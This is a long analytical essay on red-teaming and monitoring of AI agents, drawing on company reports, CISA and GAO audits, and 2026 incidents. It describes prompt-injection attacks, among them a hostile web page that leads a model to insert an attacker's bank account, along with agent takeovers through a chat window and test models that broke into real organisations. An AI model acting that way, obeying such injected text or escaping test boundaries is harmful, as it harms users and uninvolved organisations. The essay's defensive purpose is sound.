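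OpenAI says it can test its own agents better than anyone else. In the Atlas post, it lists three advantages over outside attackers: full access to its models, knowledge of its defences and computing power. Its attacking model can read the browser agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outside users. OpenAI also has a reason to keep GPT-Red to itself, since the model would be useful to criminals. Only OpenAI can retrain the agent's model, no matter who finds an attack.

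The reply is convincing about who should do much of the attacking, but these advantages have limits. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that outside researchers independently discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack at about the same time. Attacks can also be cheap, as Shi and colleagues found with Gemini. An attacker needs only one weakness that works, so they don't need the scale that a company needs to find and repair many.

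Privileged access also doesn't justify having the company choose the test and report the score. An outside body could write scenarios the company hasn't seen, have the company run its attacks on them, and publish the results whatever they were. OpenAI partly does this by using scenarios and attacks from a public competition, and Google by paying outsiders to attack its products, but both companies still decide what to publish. Outside reviewers have also begun to examine companies' monitoring, which provides a different kind of evidence.

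Some of the companies' statements are more credible because they are unflattering. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, and that it took control of a vending machine in OpenAI's office. But these admissions mostly concern older models or another company's agent, and they make GPT-5.6 look better by comparison. On unseen tasks, some types of attack on GPT-5.6 succeeded almost half the time, and that result is harder to explain as advertising.

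### Very few figures on detection

The imbalance is plain when the two kinds of figure are side by side:

| Account | Figures on resisting attacks | Figures on detecting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Atlas | None | None |
| OpenAI on GPT-Red | Success rates for several models and types of attack | None |
| Google on Workspace | None, only a statement that success rates fell | None |
| Microsoft's review of its products | None | None |
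| Microsoft on Perception | None | None, only the share of alerts that an agent can triage |

Google has published detection and false-alarm rates for several classifiers elsewhere, but Shi and colleagues measured these in a research setting, not on the Workspace system that Gavish describes. Companies may have good reasons to keep such figures private, since attackers could learn from a low detection rate that they were likely to go unnoticed. That risk seems smaller for a figure that covers many kinds of attack without revealing the detection rules.

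Google could measure detection rates with the test it already runs by counting how many attack variants each classifier flags, as well as how many attacks succeed. Running the same classifiers on a large sample of harmless emails would give their false-alarm rates. Both rates would be more useful to a blue team than another figure for attack success.

OpenAI may be able to detect some attacks from its models' full reasoning, which it doesn't show to outside users. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a document about a children's sports camp, and a hostile web page contains text meant to add instructions to the document to pay the fees into an attacker's account. GPT-5.1 puts the account number in the document. GPT-5.6 ignores the injected text, and its reasoning says that the page "contains malicious prompt injection". A monitor that read this reasoning could raise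 an alert and warn other users about the page. It would miss some attacks, because in some of the other examples GPT-5.6 carries on with the task without mentioning the attack. A company whose agent had resisted an attack would probably have to rely on OpenAI to tell it.

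## Case reports, audits and surveys of what happens to the findings

AI companies have published little about what their monitoring misses, but US government agencies have been much more open about ordinary computer systems. Their red teams have attacked government networks and weapons for years, and auditors have later checked whether the problems were fixed. The reports concern servers, laptops and passwords, but many of the failures are organisational, such as an alert that nobody read, and could happen just as easily with AI agents.

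### Five months unseen at a federal organisation

In 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA spent about eight months testing a large civilian federal organisation. For the first five months, its red team worked covertly. It got in through a web server with a known flaw, and separately through a phishing email, and eventually controlled the organisation's entire Windows network. From there it reached a computer at another federal organisation. According to CISA's July 2024 advisory, the red team remained undetected throughout this period.

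Several people each had part of the evidence of the red team's intrusion, but nobody put it together. Security software quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the program in the first phishing email, but reading its alerts wasn't always part of the defenders' daily routine. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network behaviour, but the security operations centre, which was responsible for monitoring, knew nothing about it. Forensic staff wrote a report on the break-in at the web server but missed how far the intruders had spread.

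The red team could also watch the defenders. Administrators collected evidence on machines that the red team already controlled, so the red team saw the investigation and moved to new files and a new server. The organisation had also stored some of its detection rules where any user could read them, so the red team learned where to put its programs to avoid detection. A company should therefore check whether any of its AI agents can read the rules meant to detect them.

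The organisation kept certain logs for only 60 to 90 days, so records from the first weeks could have expired before the five months were over. Short log retention matters for agents too, because hostile documents can go unread for months.

After five months, CISA told the security operations centre about the test, and the two sides worked together for another three months. This phase was less open than the exercises in SCYTHE's framework, where the red team shares its screen. CISA didn't reveal which machines, files and internet addresses it had used, so that the defenders would have to develop their own ways of finding them.

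The defenders' experience supports Bianco's case for detecting behaviour. After they found one of the red team's programs, they wrote rules to detect how it loaded itself. The rules uncovered several similar programs but none of the other six systems that the red team was using to control machines remotely. CISA also reports that the defenders were used to catching internal red teams that used particular methods, and that a new attacker with different methods got past nearly all their detections. A company that always tests its agents with the same red team and the same library of attacks could be just as unprepared for a new attacker.

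CISA credits the joint phase with "measurable improvements in response times" for known techniques and new detections that uncovered activity the defenders had missed. Once the defenders read the security software's alerts promptly, they began to spot new attempts to move between machines. CISA gives no figures for these improvements, and its only percentages concern prevention. The organisation removed more than 30% of its service accounts, which programs use to log in, and later changed over 85% of the passwords on such accounts.

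The CISA case is useful evidence that working openly with the red team after a covert test can improve detection, because the same defenders had missed so much beforehand. It can't show how much of the improvement came from this collaboration, since the defenders also had expert help and knew an intruder was present. CISA doesn't report a second covert test, which would have shown whether they could detect a new attack without warning.

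### An organisation that already knew its weak point

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a test of about three months requested by a critical infrastructure organisation. The red team got in through a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a web server. The web shell was probably left over from earlier security testing.

The organisation's security team had already warned management about the outdated software on that server, and management had accepted the risk. The security team then invited outsiders to look for weaknesses, and one of them broke in through the same software. After the break-in, management supported a repair, and the team installed a firewall for web traffic. But the team left it in monitoring mode, so it could record attacks but not block them. A single retest would have shown that the weakness was still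 open.

The defenders did better once CISA officially told them about the weakness. They searched for intruders and, over several weeks, cut off much of the red team's access, until it had a foothold on only four machines. They found one compromised server because a powerful login key was being used at unusual times and for unusually long sessions. Eventually, the organisers asked the defenders to stop blocking the red team so that the test could continue. The defenders did much worse on the Windows network, where they missed several of the red team's most serious attacks.

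In the last part of the test, the red team stopped hiding and carried out 13 actions designed to provoke a response. In two of them, it created administrator accounts, one on a workstation and one on a server. An automated process removed the new accounts' privileges, but no alert fired, so the organisation stopped the attack without knowing about it. The red team also ran imitation ransomware on nine people's computers. Two of them reported it, and another kept closing the program and carried on working.

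In another action, the red team created accounts with control over the whole Windows network. The organisation had an alert for this, but it was switched off. After the organisers and the red team discovered the problem, the organisation enabled the alert and the red team repeated the action. This time the alert appeared on the monitoring dashboard. The fix probably took minutes. The retest showed that the alert worked for that action, but not whether an analyst would act on it on an ordinary day.

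Both organisations had examples of all five causes of a missed attack:

| Cause | Federal organisation | Critical infrastructure organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | One log kept a program's name but not its location, so a disguised copy looked genuine | Some old machines had no security software, and the red team stayed on them for months |
| Recorded but not collected | Defenders didn't collect one type of network record because they thought a parent organisation was monitoring it | Defenders had to search Linux machines one at a time for signs of the intruders |
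| Collected, but no detection | Important records went into long-term storage without analysis | No rule looked for unusual searches of the directory of users and computers |
| Detection did not fire | Rules looked for particular tools and had broad exceptions | The alert for new network-wide administrator accounts was switched off |
| Alert fired, but nobody acted | Staff didn't always review the security software's alerts | Nobody read the alert about the first phishing program |

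An earlier CISA test, in 2022, had a similar result at a large infrastructure organisation with generally mature security. According to a copy of CISA's advisory, the organisation detected nothing, even when the red team tried to set off a response. However, multi-factor authentication kept the red team out of one sensitive system. A company that judged its monitoring by whether attackers reached that system would have wrongly concluded that the monitoring worked.

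Three published tests can't establish how common these failures are. CISA chose which cases to write up, and an advisory about an organisation that detected everything would offer fewer lessons. CISA says that its red teams often gain access to the system that controls Windows accounts, and that few defenders can secure and monitor that system quickly and effectively. This suggests the published cases aren't unusual, but CISA gives no count.

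### Known weaknesses that stayed open

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed cybersecurity tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. GAO found that nearly all the major weapons programmes tested in that period had weaknesses that could endanger a mission. Some of these weaknesses were already known. One programme had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control of the system. Officials said they had found a solution but a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place. In another test, the red team exploited ten weaknesses that earlier assessments had identified.

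The one-in-20 figure comes from a single test report that GAO used as an example, so it isn't an estimate of how many weaknesses the US military repairs.

Some delays had better explanations. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months. Testing matters more for an aircraft than for an email system because a faulty patch could be catastrophic. Companies with AI agents face a milder form of this problem, since retraining a model or tightening its permissions can disrupt useful work. A temporary rule, like those Google uses for urgent repairs, can help in the meantime.

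GAO also found that operators failed to notice attacks. One red team worked for several weeks without being noticed, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". In a third test, the intrusion detection system correctly identified the attack, but its warning light was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. In a fourth, the testers imitated an attack by restarting the system, and the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed without explanation. If an AI agent regularly fails or behaves oddly, an attack could go unnoticed in the same way.

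Many programme officials believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Officials at one agency could list the controls they had installed but had no test results showing that the controls worked. Officials from other programmes dismissed the tests as unrealistic because the testers had more information than an enemy would. The testers replied that an enemy would have far more time. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system.

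DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) deals more directly with what happens after a red team reports. In 2012 the Office of Inspector General (OIG), the US Defense Department's internal auditor, had found that parts of the department weren't effectively fixing the weaknesses red teams identified, or tracking them in the plans that department rules required. Everyone agreed with its recommendations, but when the auditors returned several years later, the fixes and the tracking were still inconsistent.

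The auditors gave several reasons. Some parts of the department hadn't worked out how a weakness would affect their mission, or hadn't set aside resources for the most important repairs. Some hadn't passed the red team's report to the people who needed to act on it. No one was responsible for making sure that repairs happened across the department. These are organizational problems that a better red team would not have solved.

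The audit made 14 recommendations. One was closed by the time of publication, and the federal listing for DoD OIG (2020) still shows four as open. One of the four asks US Southern Command, a regional military headquarters, to rank its remaining weaknesses by risk and fix the most dangerous. The command's original reply included evidence of its efforts on 19 of the 41 weaknesses. The other three concern how many red teams the department needs, and their training and tools. A recommendation may remain open only because the auditors are waiting for evidence of work already done.

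In a separate summary, DoD OIG (2020) counted 330 cybersecurity recommendations open across the department in September 2019, some dating back to 2011. In its next summary, the office counted 459 open in August 2020. These recommendations come from audits of all kinds, so the totals don't show how often red-team findings are fixed.

| What the auditors counted | Repaired or closed | Share | What counted as progress |
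|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses from an earlier test of one weapon system | 1 of 20 | 5% | The weakness was corrected |
| Red-team findings at Southern Command | 19 of 41 | 46% | The command supplied evidence of its efforts |
| Department-wide recommendations, September 2019 | 200 of 530 | 38% | The auditors closed the recommendation |
| Department-wide recommendations, August 2020 | 197 of 656 | 30% | The auditors closed the recommendation |

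The fall from 38% to 30% doesn't necessarily mean that repairs slowed. If 330 of the 656 recommendations were left over from the previous count, auditors added 326 in 11 months while the department closed 197. The backlog would have grown by 129 even if repairs continued at the same pace. A company that uses automated tools to attack its agents could see its backlog grow for the same reason.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming needs a process for tracking findings, fixing the problems found and checking the fixes, and that without one it becomes "merely a performative exercise". They present no data, but the Defense Department's experience supports their argument. The department had accredited red teams, written rules and repeated audits, but lacked someone with the authority to make sure problems were fixed.

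### What one law firm's reports contain

In July 2026, the law firm ZwillGen described a test of an AI assistant that handles everyday tasks for consumers. The firm's testers gained full and lasting control of the assistant's computing environment using only the chat window available to any customer. They also removed its safety instructions and repurposed it for attacks on other users, according to the version republished on Mondaq. The testers had the assistant plan further attacks on its surroundings but did not carry them out, so some of the possible damage remained hypothetical.

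ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) no longer includes this case. The firm revised the page in August without explaining the change, and now describes its recent tests in general terms.

The page does describe the report clients receive, which covers what a realistic attacker could achieve, how the agent helped, whom the attack could affect, and which controls failed to prevent or detect it. The firm keeps the prompts, plans, tool calls, timestamps and logs so that others can reproduce each finding. A detection engineer could use these records to look for the same events in the client's monitoring system and find out why no alert fired.

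ZwillGen sorts its findings into ordinary security flaws, unsafe model behaviour, faults in the software that coordinates the agent, and design decisions that weaken security. These categories help send each finding to the right people, but none covers gaps in monitoring. ZwillGen also does not describe grading each attack step by whether the defenders' systems logged it or raised an alert, or repeating the attack after a fix. A client could learn that a control had failed to detect the takeover without learning whether the cause was a missing log, a faulty rule or an unread alert.

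The July version warns that an attacker can sometimes gain control of the machine that hosts an agent without leaving a trace in the agent's own logs. To detect such an attack, a blue team would need records from the machine or the cloud provider. A purple-team exercise could start by checking whether those records exist and whether any detection rule uses them.

ZwillGen sells these assessments, and outsiders can't check the case because it doesn't identify the product. The case is evidence that this kind of takeover is possible, but not of how many assistants are vulnerable.

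### Quick patches and unchecked repairs

Some companies repair weaknesses quickly when an outsider finds them. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* describes two cases involving Codewall, a security startup. Codewall says its AI agent gained full administrator access to company accounts on Jack & Jill, a recruiting platform, within an hour. Jack & Jill patched the flaws shortly after Codewall reported them. Codewall also says its agent broke into Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey, in about two hours. McKinsey confirmed the weakness and patched it within a day.

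Nobody has independently verified Codewall's account of the Jack & Jill attack. In the McKinsey case, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian found the attack technically plausible but thought Codewall had overstated what it demonstrated and blurred the difference between being able to reach data and taking it. McKinsey says a forensic investigation found no unauthorised access to client data.

These repairs may have been faster than usual. A company has a strong reason to act when an outsider is about to publish its weakness, but an internal red team's findings usually lack that pressure. A fast patch also doesn't show whether the company's monitoring works. After repairing a flaw, the company still has to find out whether a real attacker used it first, and it needs good logs to do that reliably.

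Other findings become public before anyone has arranged a fix. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes a test by the security company Dreadnode in which one person, using an AI agent, ran 674 attacks on Meta's open model Llama Scout in about three hours. The attacks succeeded 85% of the time. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote Dreadnode's paper, said he had not coordinated with Meta before publishing and had not checked whether later versions of the model resisted the same attacks.

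At that pace, the tool completed an attack about every 16 seconds. No team could investigate and repair findings that quickly, but many of them would be variations on the same weakness, so a company that adopts such a tool will need to group its findings by cause before assigning them. Otherwise, the company may add to its list of open findings without becoming any safer.

Two AI-safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, as The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two groups published their findings in October 2026 without having verified the company's repairs.

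### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, some tests of AI models caused security incidents. The company Irregular builds imitation networks in which AI models can act as hackers without hurting anyone. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that some of these networks were connected to the real internet in the summer of 2026. The models being tested belonged to companies including Anthropic and OpenAI.

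Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April. One model's hostile software package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

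The headline of Centers's article for Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, accuses Irregular of refusing to share how bad the problem was. According to the article, critics called the damage report "marketing spin". Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence that the break-ins happened, because the company had little to gain from admitting them, but weaker evidence of their full extent, because it was reporting on its own failure.

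Rules of engagement can't contain a test if the network doesn't enforce them. If testers tell a model that everything around it is simulated, it may treat a real company as part of the exercise. It is safer to block all outside connections by default and to test the block before the model starts. Testers can do this by trying to open a harmless public website from inside the test network, and they should stop if the page loads.

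The network also needs a detection rule, because someone may change its settings after that check. The rule could raise an alert whenever the test network contacts an outside address, which would cause almost no false alarms if the network is properly isolated. The alert should go to someone who can stop the test immediately, since a fast-moving model could do considerable damage before the next morning.

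The break-ins were in effect covert tests that the affected organisations had never agreed to, so their records could be unusually good evidence about monitoring. If investigators published when each organisation's systems first logged the intruder, when an alert fired and when somebody acted on it, other defenders could learn how well ordinary detections work against an AI attacker. The report wouldn't need to name the victims or explain how the models got in.

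### Who decides what becomes public

Companies have legal reasons to keep red-team reports private. In TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law*, which covers a panel at the security conference RSAC 2026, the consultant Kip Boyle warned that the other side in a lawsuit might obtain the records of a test. He said that records showing a company knew about a weakness and chose not to repair it could become a "smoking gun".

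Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, may keep a report out of court. The panellists said that a company can't get this protection simply by copying a lawyer into its emails, and should get legal advice before the test begins. A law firm such as ZwillGen may find privilege easier to arrange, which could be one reason clients hire lawyers to run such tests. But good records also help a company legally. David Patariu, an attorney on the panel, said that regulators and boards will ask what a company found and how it dealt with the findings.

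These incentives affect which cases the public sees. A company is more likely to describe a weakness after repairing it, so its published cases will make its repair record look better than it is. A security startup has more to gain from describing a dramatic break-in than a test that found nothing. CISA's advisories probably over-represent organisations with many weaknesses, and CISA writes them together with the organisations it tested, which may soften some of the details. Adding more cases from the same sources wouldn't remove these biases.

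Outside reviewers may have to accept limits in return for access. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI had legitimate secrets to protect, but readers can't judge how serious the omissions were. The reviewers expect future reviews to be more transparent.

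A survey could in principle show how often companies fix the weaknesses found in their AI agents, but the result would depend heavily on who replied. Suppose 400 of 1,000 companies fix most of the weaknesses and 600 don't. If 35% of the first group and 10% of the second answer the survey, there will be 140 replies from the first group and 60 from the second. Companies that fix most weaknesses would then make up 70% of respondents, but only 40% of all companies.

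The sponsor also affects who takes part. A company that sells security tests can easily survey its own customers, but they have already decided to pay for testing. Picus's figures on simulated attacks, for instance, come only from its customers, so other companies may do better or worse.

Survey answers about purple-team exercises are also hard to interpret because the term covers several activities. A bank might say it runs them because it held a tabletop discussion, and an AI developer might say so because it retrains its models on successful attacks. Neither answer would show that attackers and defenders had checked any alerts together. Researchers would learn more by asking how many attacks went undetected in the company's last exercise, how many of those raised an alert when the red team repeated them, and whether anyone outside the team responsible for the fixes had checked the result.
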